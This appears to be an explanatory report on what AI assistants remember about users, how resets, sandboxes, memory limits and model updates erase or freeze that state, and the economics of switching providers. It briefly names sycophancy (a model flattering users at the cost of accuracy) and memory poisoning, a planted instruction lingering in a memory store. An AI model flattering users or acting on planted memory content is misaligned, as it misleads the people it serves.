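# How the cost of losing memory and personalization affects the limits people put on AI systems

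## What do AI systems learn about their users, and which restrictions can erase it?

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are programs that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks on request. People call an assistant an agent when it also acts for them, for instance by editing files or placing orders. Each assistant runs on a language model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model can turn an input text, called the prompt, into a useful continuation.

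Most users of a product share the same model weights, but the assistant comes to fit each of them differently because the software around the model keeps records of what they have said, which files they supplied and what they allowed it to do. Personalized state is everything stored or adjusted in a deployed AI system that makes it fit a particular user or organisation.

People also put limits on AI systems, for reasons ranging from privacy to fear of damage. They switch memory off, confine an agent to one folder, or replace the model with a newer one. Only some of these limits destroy personalized state. How much users value that state may affect which limits they accept. There is little direct evidence on whether it does, and the question makes sense only once we know what users could lose and which limits would take it away.

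### Where personalized state sits

The current conversation is the most short-lived part of what an AI system learns about its user. A language model has no record of earlier messages, so the software sends them again with each new one. In *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Sampson and Bogen (2025) compare this short-term memory to sticky notes, which are quick to use but not durable and easy to overload. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how much this memory can hold. When the user starts a new conversation, the information is lost unless it has been copied elsewhere.

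Saved memories and chat history last longer, and they are stored separately. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes saved memories as details that a user asks ChatGPT to keep, or that ChatGPT saves as useful context. Deleting the chat in which a detail came up does not delete the saved memory. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, and its newest memory system maintains a running summary of them. Claude files its memories under topics that the user can open, correct or delete one at a time, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On paid plans, it can also search old chats. Gemini generates what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalised insights" from saved chats, and eligible users can edit a summary of them. Much of this builds up without any decision by the user. Anthropic, for example, turns memory on by default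 for individual accounts.

Custom instructions are guidance the user writes, such as a preferred tone or a rule about spelling. Project files are documents the user attaches to a particular project. Both are usually kept longer than chats. Gemini keeps a user's instructions until the user deletes them, while Google deletes chat activity after 18 months unless the user chooses another period.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses instruction files that people write and notes that it writes for itself. The notes record the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, decisions and deadlines in the current work, and where to look for outside information. Anthropic designed the agent to leave out anything it could work out from the program code. The notes are therefore small, and comparatively hard to replace because they hold mostly what nobody could recover by rereading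 the project.

Permission settings are both personalized state and a record of limits the user has already relaxed. Gemini lets a user answer a request to act with "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" or "Always allow". After a year of such answers, the agent interrupts less often. These settings can also be lost. When Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's mail, photos and searches, it reset users' existing connections to Google Workspace and Google Photos, and they had to connect those apps again.

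Some organisations also hold fine-tuned weights, which are the product of further training on their own examples.

The last kind is what users learn about the model. People who work with one model for months find out which requests it handles badly, how much detail it needs and when to distrust it. Import tools such as the one described in Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* carry over preferences, facts and old chats, but no export contains this knowledge. Users do write a little of it into instruction files, where a rule meant to correct one model's habit can remain after the habit has gone. Claude Code has a command that checks these files for problems, and Anthropic lists instructions "written for older models" as one of them.

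### How an assistant stores a memory, and how fine-tuning differs

Claude Code shows the mechanism most plainly, because its memory is a folder of text files that anyone can open. Anthropic describes the cycle in enough detail to follow a single note through it:

1. The user corrects the agent during a session, say by telling it that the tests need a database running on the same computer. The model judges that this will matter again and issues a command to write it down.
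2. The software saves the note as a text file on the user's machine, with the time of writing, and the agent adds an entry to an index file.
3. The session ends. The model's weights are exactly what they were before.
4. At the start of the next session the software reads the first 200 lines of the index, or the first 25 kilobytes if that comes sooner, and puts them into the prompt. The model now has the entry in front of it along with the user's first message, and it can open the full note if it needs the detail.

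Anything in the index beyond the limit does not load at the start, so a memory can remain intact on the disk but have no effect.

Chat assistants follow the same pattern, but selecting what to include is harder. Google notes that one person's emails and photos often exceed even Gemini's context window of a million tokens (word fragments) by orders of magnitude, so the software has to select pieces to put in the prompt. ChatGPT searches a user's history for relevant context only when that seems likely to improve the answer.

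Memory selection goes wrong fairly often. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports large gains in OpenAI's internal evaluations between 2025 and 2026: factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to stated preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. Even with its memory intact, ChatGPT still makes mistakes of these kinds some of the time, so users who judge a memory store's value by its size will probably overestimate how much they would lose in a reset.

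Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers collect examples of the output they want, such as a law firm's past letters. A training procedure runs the model on each example, measures how much its output differs from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the model tends to use the examples' style and vocabulary without a reminder in the prompt. Sampson and Bogen likewise distinguish fine-tuning from long-term memory, which leaves the underlying model unchanged.

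A user can read and delete individual entries in a memory store. Fine-tuning spreads what the examples taught across millions of numbers in the model's weights, so removing one fact usually means going back to an earlier copy or training again. Fine-tuning also changes only the model it is applied to. To get the same effect in a successor, the organisation must repeat the training, which it can do only if it kept the examples.

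Few people have a model fine-tuned just for them. Sampson and Bogen found that developers mostly fine-tune for groups of users or for fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Sampson and Bogen treat fine-tuning for a single user as conceivable but not common. The weights matter to ordinary users because the provider can replace them for everyone at once.

### What each restriction does

Turning memory off stops the assistant from using saved memories or adding new ones, but whether it erases the existing ones depends on the product. Claude lets users pause memory, which keeps everything already saved. In ChatGPT, turning memory off leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. But some accounts have a separate setting for referring to chat history. If the user turns that off, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from those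 chats for deletion within 30 days.

Anthropic recently changed what happens when an owner turns off Claude's memory for an organisation. In the August 2026 version of its help page, Anthropic warned that doing so would permanently delete the memories of everyone in the organisation. By late November, Anthropic kept the memories instead. Neither Claude nor the members could access them while memory was off, but Claude could use them again once an owner turned it back on. In this case, the provider decides how much a restriction erases, and it can reverse that decision.

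A reset erases some or all of a system's personalized state. Claude's reset deletes all memories, including those of projects, and the user cannot undo it. Resets often leave some information behind, however. To remove one remembered fact from ChatGPT, a user must delete the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, and clear it from the memory summary, files and connected apps. Google tells Gemini users to delete the chats and disconnect the app that holds the information, because either source can bring it back if it remains. These leftovers make it harder to remove a fact, but they can also restore part of what a user lost in a reset they regret.

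A rollback restores a model or a memory store to an earlier saved version, erasing any later changes. Some ChatGPT accounts have a version history for saved memories.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, accounts and networks an AI system can reach. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only inside the current working folder and contact only approved internet domains. The operating system enforces these limits on every program the agent starts. Another restriction, per-action approval, requires the agent to ask before every step. Anthropic argues for sandboxes partly because people get tired of constant approval requests and start clicking "approve" without reading them.

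Neither measure deletes saved information, but isolation can make it inaccessible. Claude Code's notes stay on one machine, so the agent can't use them in a cloud environment. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for handing over longer tasks, uses memory when it runs in the cloud but not when it runs on the user's own computer.

Limits on what an AI system may write to memory prevent information from being saved. By default, Claude does not save information about health, religion or politics, and it never saves government ID numbers or immigration status, even on request. Such limits can also erase information already saved. If a user allows sensitive topics and later withdraws that permission, the existing sensitive entries are deleted.

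A model update replaces the model behind a product or application with another version. Pinning keeps an application on one dated version of the model. A provider retires a model by withdrawing it from use, usually after a notice period called deprecation.

Much of the interest in restricting memory and replacing models comes from two hazards, sycophancy and memory poisoning. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. Memory poisoning is putting false or hostile content in a memory store so that it affects later sessions.

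The table shows how each restriction affects each kind of state. "Freezes" means the state survives but stops changing or is no longer used. Products differ, so the entries give the usual case.

| Restriction | Current conversation | Saved memories and chat history | Custom instructions and project files | Agent's own files | Permission settings | Fine-tuned weights | User's knowledge of the model |
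|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory switched off | Leaves alone | Freezes memories, leaves chats | Leaves alone | Freezes notes if the switch covers them | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Reset of the memory store | Leaves alone | Erases memories, leaves chats | Leaves alone, though project memory may go | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Full reset | Erases | Erases | Erases | Erases | Erases | Erases | Leaves alone |
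| Rollback of the memory store | Leaves alone | Erases later memories, leaves chats | Leaves alone | Erases later notes if the saved version covers them | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Sandbox | Leaves alone | Freezes what it cannot reach | Freezes what lies outside | Freezes what lies outside | Freezes permissions beyond its boundary | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Approval of each action | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Freezes standing approvals | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
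| Limits on writing to memory | Leaves alone | Blocks new entries, may erase forbidden ones | Leaves alone | Blocks new notes if the limit covers them | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Model update or model rollback | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves the text, which may fit less well | Leaves the text, which may fit less well | Usually leaves alone | Erases until someone repeats the training | Erases in part |
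| Pinning | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Freezes | Freezes, so it stays valid |
| Retirement | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves the text, which may fit less well | Leaves the text, which may fit less well | Usually leaves alone | Erases, unless the organisation has its own copy | Erases in part |

Sandboxes and approvals most directly restrict what an agent can do, but they do not erase anything it has learned about its user. Fear of losing that information permanently is a reason to resist resets, rollbacks and model changes. If long-term users also resist sandboxes, they must have another reason, such as the inconvenience of working temporarily without that information, or trust in the agent that has grown over the same months.

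A hypothetical freelance translator has worked with one assistant for a year. It has saved several dozen memories about her clients. She has written an instruction to use British spelling and attached a glossary of legal terms to a project. An agent on her laptop prepares files for delivery, keeps notes on each client's formats, and has standing permission to read the mail folder where orders arrive. No one has fine-tuned the model for her, but she has learned that it smooths over awkward passages in contracts, so she always asks for a literal draft first.

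Suppose one client's preferences start turning up in work for another, and she resets the memory store. This deletes the client memories, but her old chats remain, and with some effort she can rebuild the useful part from them. The reset doesn't affect the glossary, the spelling rule, the agent's notes or the mail permission. Pausing memory would also have stopped the mix-ups, without any permanent loss.

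Suppose instead that a client with confidential papers asks her to run the agent in a sandbox, confined to a single folder. The agent can no longer read the mail folder, so she copies the orders across by hand. If the sandbox is on a remote machine, the agent also starts without its notes on formats. The sandbox deletes nothing, so the agent regains access to the mail and the notes when she lifts the restriction. The sandbox gives only limited protection, since Anthropic points out that isolation does not change what the software sends to the model, and the client's text still goes to the provider.

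A model update disrupts her work, although it looks the mildest of the three on her settings page, where every memory, file and permission is still in place. She used to ask for a literal draft because the old model's English was too smooth. The new model doesn't have that fault, so the same request produces English too stiff to use. She has no backup to restore, so she has to find out again, contract by contract, where the model goes wrong.

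## Why might someone restrict an AI less, or more, when it knows them well?

The translator could reset her memory store without losing much because most of what mattered in it was still in her old chats. Without those chats, she might have put up with the mix-ups instead. A reset protects her from some harm but erases something she values, and she loses more as the assistant becomes better suited to her. But a store holding a year of client details would also do more damage if it leaked, which is a reason to limit the assistant more tightly.

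### When a reset is worth its cost

Suppose a user suspects that something is wrong with an assistant's memory. It may contain false information, or details that other people could get at. The user gains from a reset when

p × e × h > (1 − r)V + c

The left side is the expected benefit of a reset, where p is the chance that something is wrong, h is the harm to the user if so, and e is the share of that harm a reset would prevent. That share is usually below 1, because a reset cannot retrieve a file the agent has already sent to the wrong person.

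The right side is the cost of resetting. V is how much more the personalized state is worth to the user than starting afresh. The recoverable share, r, is the fraction of V that the user can restore through export, backup or rebuilding without also restoring the fault. The effort of resetting is c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the translator's memory store saves her $40 of work a month and she expects to use it for another year, so V is $480. She puts the chance of a serious fault at one in ten and the harm at $2,000, of which a reset would prevent 90%. The expected benefit of resetting is 0.1 × 0.9 × $2,000, or $180. If the reset takes no effort and she can recover nothing, she loses $480 by resetting, so she keeps the memory. If she can recover three quarters of its value, she loses only $120, so she resets, even though the danger is the same.

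| Case | Benefit to the user | Cost to the user | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing recoverable | $180 | $480 | Keep |
| Three quarters recoverable | $180 | $120 | Reset |
| Three quarters recoverable, with $80 of effort | $180 | $200 | Keep |
| Three quarters recoverable, half the harm falls on others | $90 | $120 | Keep |

In the last case, half of the $2,000 falls on the translator's clients, whose papers might leak. She counts only her own half, so she keeps the memory. A reset would be better overall, because it would prevent $180 of expected harm to her and her clients at a cost of $120.

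Users may erase too little because they bear the loss themselves, but an administrator who switches off memory for a whole company, or a provider that retires a model, bears little of that loss and may erase too much.

Effort can also determine whether someone restricts an AI. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) argues that people should run personalization for themselves, but concedes that downloading personal data is cumbersome and that the total burden may be more than most users will accept. AI may remove much of this effort. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) says agents will be able to handle the entire process of switching products, so users will be locked in mainly by context they cannot export and by other people's refusal to move. In the rule, c would then shrink toward zero, but (1 − r)V would remain.

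### What happens as the memory becomes more valuable

The most direct effect is that people reset and update the AI less often. If the translator can recover three quarters of her memory store's value after a reset, she stops resetting once the store is worth more than $720, because each reset would then lose her more than $180. The same reasoning applies to model updates.

A valuable memory is also more worth protecting. Backups raise r, limits on what the assistant may write to memory can lower p, and pinning the model keeps the user's knowledge of it valid. In the example, a translator with no backup keeps her memory and faces an expected harm of $200. With a backup that saves three quarters of the value, she resets, loses $120 and still faces $20 of expected harm, for a total of $140. The backup is therefore worth up to $60 to her, even if she never loses the memory by accident. Someone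 who refuses resets may still be willing to accept other restrictions that help preserve what the assistant has stored.

The third effect is exposure. In *Beyond Provenance*, an economic model of personalized AI memory, Chen, Qin and Lin (2026) point out that a record of how someone weighs up choices can improve many later decisions, whereas a single fact saves one lookup. The same record also exposes the person more, and in their model each further use adds to the exposure. Users seem willing to pay for some protection. From a survey of 1,999 American users, Zou (2026) estimated in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, and more when the task was sensitive.

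The rule's prediction changes if greater exposure raises the possible harm along with the memory's value. Suppose the translator's memory doubles in value to $960 and the possible harm doubles to $4,000. If three quarters of the memory is recoverable, a reset has a benefit of $360 and a cost of $240, so she still resets. If nothing is recoverable, the cost is $960 and she still keeps the memory. When harm grows in proportion to the memory's value, V, and effort is negligible, V cancels out of the decision. A more valuable memory makes resets rarer only if the harm grows more slowly than the value.

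The contents of the memory therefore matter a great deal. A long list of spelling and formatting preferences saves time and would embarrass nobody, but the danger of keeping a file of medical worries or clients' secrets may grow faster than its usefulness. The user has options besides a reset, such as running the AI in a sandbox or barring it from saving certain topics.

These effects apply to different restrictions, so one person can tighten some and loosen others. The translator might pin her model and refuse every update, but let the agent send finished files without asking because its notes on each client have proved reliable. She would be limiting how the provider can change the system while giving the system more freedom to act. Finding out whether long-term users grant more freedom requires data on permissions. A study that only counted restrictions would miss the pattern, since her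 total might stay the same.

### Switching costs

Economists have studied the right side of the rule for decades, mostly in markets where customers choose between rival sellers. A switching cost is what a user loses or spends by changing products, beyond any difference in price or quality. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain that it arises when a customer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to make it again for another. Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, showed that these costs can make products that are alike before purchase different afterwards. Two assistants may suit a new user equally well, but they won't be equally suitable for someone who has spent a year teaching one of them.

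Farrell and Klemperer separate learning costs from transactional costs. A customer who has learned to use two products can go back to the first without learning it again. A transactional cost, such as returning rented equipment, recurs with every switch. Changing assistants involves both. The translator has to find out where a new model makes mistakes, and she has to transfer her files and memories. If she later returns, her knowledge of the old model will help only if the provider hasn't replaced it.

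Most of this theory concerns moves between companies, but Farrell and Klemperer note that switching costs can also arise between one company's own products, as they did with IBM's computers until IBM introduced its compatible System/360 family. A model update also creates switching costs, because the customer stays with the same provider but has to repeat part of the investment. People who don't want to leave a provider may therefore resist an update for the same reasons that would keep others from leaving.

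The simplest model in this literature shows how switching costs give a seller power. Two identical firms sell to one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs a firm c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing firms costs the customer s.

1. In the second period, the rival can offer a price as low as c₂. The firm that already has the customer can charge just under c₂ + s, because leaving would cost the customer s on top of the rival's price.
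2. Both firms foresee this extra profit, so they compete for the customer in the first period until the price falls to c₁ − s.
3. Over both periods the customer pays c₁ + c₂, the same as if switching were free.

For an AI assistant, s is roughly (1 − r)V + c. If the translator can take nothing with her, her provider could make its terms worse by almost $480 before she left. If she can take three quarters of the value, that margin falls to $120. The worse terms could be a higher price, a limit she dislikes, or weaker privacy.

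The early discount does not always make up for this. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, reports that switching costs raise firms' profits and lower social welfare in most theoretical models, although convincing empirical evidence was scarce. Customers who stay to avoid the cost can end up with a product that suits them badly. An established provider also has little reason to increase r, and in Chen and colleagues' model, none offers portability voluntarily. Rivals have the opposite incentive, as Google's import tool illustrates.

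### Sensible caution and bias

A user who refuses a reset may be making a sound decision. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) list several good reasons for staying with an existing choice. The drawbacks of switching may outweigh the benefits of the better option. The alternative may be uncertain, while the current choice has proved reliable. Comparing the options also takes time, so it can be reasonable to do it once and keep the choice until something important changes.

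Samuelson and Zeckhauser's data on health insurance at one university show how hard it is to tell good reasons from bias. Only 9.8% of staff who enrolled in 1986 chose the long-established plan, compared with 31.0% of earlier enrollees. About 3.6% of people changed plans in the following year, roughly a tenth of the rate needed for the two groups to look alike. They regard this as strong evidence of bias. But when a cheaper version of the established plan appeared that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 of the 770 transfers in a single year were from the standard version to the cheaper one. Familiarity and easy comparison probably helped, but people moved much more readily when they could keep a relationship they had built up, as an AI user could if the recoverable share were high.

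Their experiments are stronger evidence of bias, because the choices were hypothetical and people lost nothing by switching. People still favoured whichever option the experimenters described as the existing one.

Part of the explanation may be the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe an experiment with 77 students. Some received a coffee mug and named the lowest price at which they would sell it, while others chose between receiving a mug and receiving various sums of money. Both groups were choosing between a mug and cash, but the typical owner wanted $7.12 and the typical chooser only $3.12. In a related experiment, students who were given a pen were more reluctant to part with it but did not rate it as more attractive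 than other students did. A user might likewise know roughly how useful a memory store is and still demand too much to give it up.

Economists usually explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* and found that people weigh losses, on average, 1.955 times as much as gains. If the translator gave that weight to her lost memory but not to the possible harm, her $120 loss would feel like about $235, and she would refuse a worthwhile reset.

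She might not weigh them so unevenly, since the harm is a loss too. The more relevant difference is that a reset causes a certain loss, while the harm is only possible. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) draw on earlier work showing that people find certain losses especially hard to accept. Also, not everyone is loss-averse. In three representative American surveys with 3,000 participants in total, Wang, Camerer and colleagues (2024) found that about half the population would accept gambles that risked a loss and were unfavourable on average.

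Sunk-cost reasoning is a separate mistake: continuing something because of what one has already put into it. Arkes and Blumer tested it by selling theatre season tickets at three randomly assigned prices. Over the first five plays, people who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with about 3.3 for those who got a discount. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

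The rule should count the ten hours the translator would need to rebuild her client notes, but not the ten hours she has already spent on them, because no choice can recover those. A free and perfect backup would help show which hours are influencing a user's decision. With such a backup (r = 1 and c = 0), a user has nothing to lose from a reset and should accept one even when the risk is slight. Someone who still refuses either distrusts the backup or is attached to the memory for some reason outside the rule.

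None of these experiments involved AI memory. They make it plausible that users overvalue what an assistant has stored, but they don't show by how much.

### Memory as a source of power

The rule assumes that the user weighs costs from a fixed position. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that a long shared history can change that position. They define memory power asymmetry as an imbalance that arises when one side of a relationship can record, keep, retrieve and combine their shared history far better than the other. In a relationship between people, both sides forget, but a company that runs an AI assistant can keep everything, and the user may be unable to check the company's account of what happened.

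Several of their propositions bear on the restrictions people choose:

- The greater the asymmetry, the more users depend on the assistant's memory and the less they trust their own.
- Greater asymmetry raises the cost of switching and helps leading companies keep their customers. Rights to move data between providers weaken this effect.
- Users also feel more vulnerable and less in control, especially when the company collects or uses memories covertly.
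- More memory improves well-being up to a point and reduces it beyond that. The turning point comes earlier for people who worry about privacy and later for those who trust the provider.

Dependence could affect the rule in a way that V alone does not capture. If the translator stops remembering her clients' preferences because the assistant does it for her, she can no longer rebuild them herself. The recoverable share then falls as the memory becomes more valuable, and both changes increase what she would lose in a reset. A sense of vulnerability, by contrast, pushes people toward deletion and tighter limits. If Dorri and Zwick are right about the turning point, the same person might resist restrictions in the first year and want more of them in the third.

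Dorri and Zwick also propose that easy resets and automatic forgetting would reduce the harm from asymmetry without necessarily removing the benefits of memory. This is close to saying that designers should lower c and raise r. But the paper is conceptual and contains no data. They suggest how researchers could test the propositions, for example by comparing an assistant that keeps conversations for 30 days with one that keeps them for two years. Until somebody runs such studies, the propositions are reasonable guesses about the direction of the effects, but not their size.

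### Where the rule is hard to apply

The chance that something is wrong, p, is the number a user is least likely to know. A memory store with one planted instruction can work normally for months, and the user grows more confident with each one. Effort already spent may add to that confidence. Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine running a company considering an aircraft project with a stronger competitor already on the market. Those told the company had already spent $10 million put the chance of success at 41% on average, against 34% for those told it had spent nothing. A user who has put a lot of work into an assistant may underestimate p in the same way.

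We can get around this by asking how likely a fault must be for a reset to be worthwhile. Rearranging the rule gives a break-even chance of ((1 − r)V + c) / (e × h). For the translator, this is about 27% if she can recover nothing and about 7% if she can recover three quarters, so with a good backup she can act on a fairly weak suspicion.

V is also uncertain, and writers disagree about how it changes over time. Brcic (2025) argues in *The Memory Wars* that an assistant's usefulness grows faster than the depth of its memory, so that leaving comes to feel like a "cognitive amputation". Brcic offers no measurements and says researchers still need to make them. Chen and colleagues instead assume that memories go stale. In their model, a person's preferences in one period equal the previous period's preferences multiplied by ρ, a number between 0 and 1, plus a random change. After n periods,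 the old information keeps only ρⁿ of its original weight. If ρ is 0.9 a month, another invented figure, 28% is left after a year.

If the memory goes stale, saving the translator $40 in the first month and 10% less in each month after that, it is worth about $287 over the year instead of $480. She would then reset if she could recover 37% of its value, rather than the 62.5% she needed before. She can slow the decline by correcting old entries, but that takes work. Chen and colleagues stress that the effort someone put into a memory doesn't prove its value, because a record that is authentic and took a lot of effort to build can still be useless for the task at hand.

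Some of the stored state may even make the assistant less useful. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes cases in which an assistant puts its picture of the user ahead of the user's current request. For example, if a translator has moved from contracts to fiction and her assistant keeps making her sentences sound like legal English, deleting the memories responsible would help her even if nothing else were wrong.

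The rule also leaves out the option to wait. If a product lets users pause memory without deleting it, the translator could switch it off for a month, at a cost of about $40 in extra work. How much she misses the memory would be a good guide to V. She would learn much less about p, since a planted instruction has no effect while the memory is off.

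## What does a user lose by moving to another provider?

The translator can find out what her assistant's memory is worth to her by pausing it for a month. Researchers have used rougher methods to estimate this value for many people. Some asked what people would pay for a personalized model, and others asked how many assistants people use and what would make them leave one. Providers have also built tools that transfer part of a user's history to a rival product, so what a user loses also depends on what those tools don't transfer.

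### What people would pay, and why they stay

The closest thing to a price comes from an experiment on fine-tuning. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each participant talked with four versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, side by side and without knowing which was which:

- the standard model
- a model fine-tuned on the pooled ratings of everyone in the original study
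- a model fine-tuned on the same ratings that had also learned a short numerical code for each person's tastes
- a model with a written description of the participant in its prompt

Participants then named the most they would pay, from $0 to $10, for a hypothetical weekly subscription to each version. The researchers used a procedure in which a price is drawn at random and people buy only if their bid is at least that high, so bidding honestly is the best strategy. Compared with the standard model, people bid $0.43 more for the individually tuned version, $0.33 more for the pooled one, and $0.22 less for the one with the written description.

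Tailoring the model to the individual added $0.10 a week, or about $5 a year, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of what participants valued came from training on other people's ratings, which a rival provider could do equally well.

PRISM-X measures a taste for certain kinds of answers and offers little evidence about memory. The written description drew low bids, and assistants also work by putting text about the user into the prompt. But that version gave shorter answers, and participants tended to prefer longer ones, which accounts for much of the penalty. Participants also had little use for stored facts, since they talked about their values, controversial topics and their wellbeing in a session that averaged 52 minutes, with no continuing work to explain again. PRISM-X also asked what people would pay to gain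 a model, and they might demand more to give one up, if the coffee-mug experiment is a guide.

Another of its results is relevant to moving. In 2023, the participants each wrote two to five sentences on how they wanted an AI to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences, and fewer than half chose to edit it. General preferences thus seem to last well and to be easy to move, since anyone can paste a few sentences into a new assistant. Most of what a user loses is probably facts about current work and what they have learned about the old model.

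Surveys of switching mostly measure satisfaction. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and asked paying users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of the 69 who paid for ChatGPT, 43.5% said they would accept the increase, 21.7% would move to a cheaper plan, 20.3% would leave for a rival, and 14.5% would give up AI tools altogether. Someone might accept the higher price to avoid losing their saved memories, but also because the product was still good value or the increase was too small to matter.

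Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible, but they inferred this from how many people use several assistants and how easy it is to open another browser tab, without measuring the costs. One of their findings could suggest that the costs are higher. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while people who had come to it from another tool rated it 2.82. Accumulated memory might explain this gap, but so might habit, or the fact that many people who disliked their first assistant had already left it.

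Zou's survey of American users has a larger and more representative sample. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. People who mainly used Gemini rated switching costs lowest, at 2.9 on a five-point scale, yet they were also the least likely to divide their tasks, at 38%. Staying with one assistant is therefore weak evidence of high switching costs. The survey estimated dollar values for privacy features but not for memory.

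The most direct evidence about memory comes from the smallest study, *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which ten adults in their twenties kept a diary of their AI use for four days and then gave interviews. All of them regularly used at least two assistants. Four said they sometimes stayed with a familiar one because explaining their background to another would take more effort than it was likely to be worth. One of the four, a wildlife photographer, stayed with Gemini for his hobbies. "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds", he said. He thought he could teach Claude the same thing if he spent a whole day on it, but he found the idea too annoying.

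That day is the only estimate of the loss in these interviews, and it comes from a man who never tried it. He also had another reason to stay with Gemini, because he liked that it identified birds as a birdwatcher would, first checking features such as the shape of the beak. Even a perfect copy of Gemini's memories of him would not transfer that method to Claude.

### The price of sending a long history elsewhere

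Developers who pay for a model by the token face a cost that is much easier to measure. The model has to process the whole history with every request, but the provider can cache the results and charge far less for the repeated part. The cache stays with the provider, so a developer who leaves has to pay to process the history again.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, released in November. They sent the same history to a DeepSeek model that already had it cached and to an Alibaba Qwen model that did not. They did this twenty times at each of three lengths, with a unique marker in every sentence so that no part could match an older cache. The table sets the cost of a cached request to the old provider at 1 and gives the other costs as rounded multiples of it.

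| Length of history | Old provider, cached | New provider, uncached | Old provider, uncached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1 | 13 | 25 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1 | 25 | 45 |
| 200,000 tokens | 1 | 26 | 47 |

Moving the shortest history cost 1,225% more than staying, and moving the longest cost 2,529% more, because the old provider had a cached copy. Without that copy, moving the history would have been 44% to 47% cheaper than re-sending it to the old provider, so on this comparison price alone can't explain why a developer would be locked in. Cached copies also get cleared, and after that the developer pays the full rate with any provider.

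The premium comes from two differences between the providers. At 100,000 tokens, Qwen split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens as DeepSeek, and its price per token for uncached text was about 20 times DeepSeek's price for cached text. Together these would make Qwen about 28 times as expensive. The measured premium is lower because DeepSeek charges its full rate for each new question and answer.

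Sending the longest history to Qwen for the first time costs about three US cents at its list price of 0.8 yuan per million tokens, and after that Qwen has its own cache. More expensive models would cost more, but nobody with a history worth $480 would stay to avoid a one-time charge of this size. Speed was a bigger problem. With the longest history, DeepSeek took 1.5 seconds to start answering from its cache, while Qwen took 70.6 seconds on the first request and 41.4 seconds even after it had cached the text. A developer would notice this difference in service quality even without a history to move.

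The switching test measures only the cost of carrying text over. Lu and colleagues did not check whether the new model used that text equally well. People on ordinary subscriptions don't pay by the token, so whatever they lose by switching must be something other than this cost.

### What the import tools carry

Ordinary users can take two things with them, a memory summary and a chat archive. The old assistant writes the summary, which lists the information it has about the user. The archive is a file of past conversations.

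Claude imports the summary. In Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the process has three steps:

1. The user copies a prompt from Anthropic into the old assistant. It asks for every stored memory and anything else the assistant has learned from past chats, including instructions about tone and format, personal details, projects, tools, and corrections the user has made. It asks for the user's own words where possible, and for confirmation that the list is complete.
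2. The user starts an import in Claude's settings and pastes in the answer.
3. Claude picks out the key information and saves it as separate memories, which the user can review.

Information can be lost during both export and import. The old assistant may leave things out of its list or get them wrong, and 9to5Google compares the same method in Gemini to a game of telephone. Claude may then drop personal details unrelated to work, because Anthropic designed its memory mainly for work, though the user can add them back by hand. The wildlife photographer might find that Claude had dropped the hobbies that kept him with Gemini, unless it treated his interest in birds as part of his job. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that imports do not always succeed.

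Gemini accepts both kinds. The user copies and pastes memories in the same way, and they appear as a new chat that Gemini can draw on later. To move the archive, the user exports it from ChatGPT or Claude as a ZIP file and uploads it to Gemini, which may take up to a day to process it. Google allows files of up to 5 GB and excludes work and school accounts. The old conversations then appear in Gemini's menu, where the user can search and continue them. Only their text transfers, according to Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini*, not project files or the images and files that the old assistant generated.

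| What the user had | In a memory summary | In a chat archive |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Yes, as the old assistant restates them | Only if the chats contain the same facts |
| Past conversations | No | Text only |
| Custom instructions | Yes, if the old assistant lists them | Only if the chats repeat them |
| Project files and generated images | No | No |
| Permissions for connected apps | No | No |
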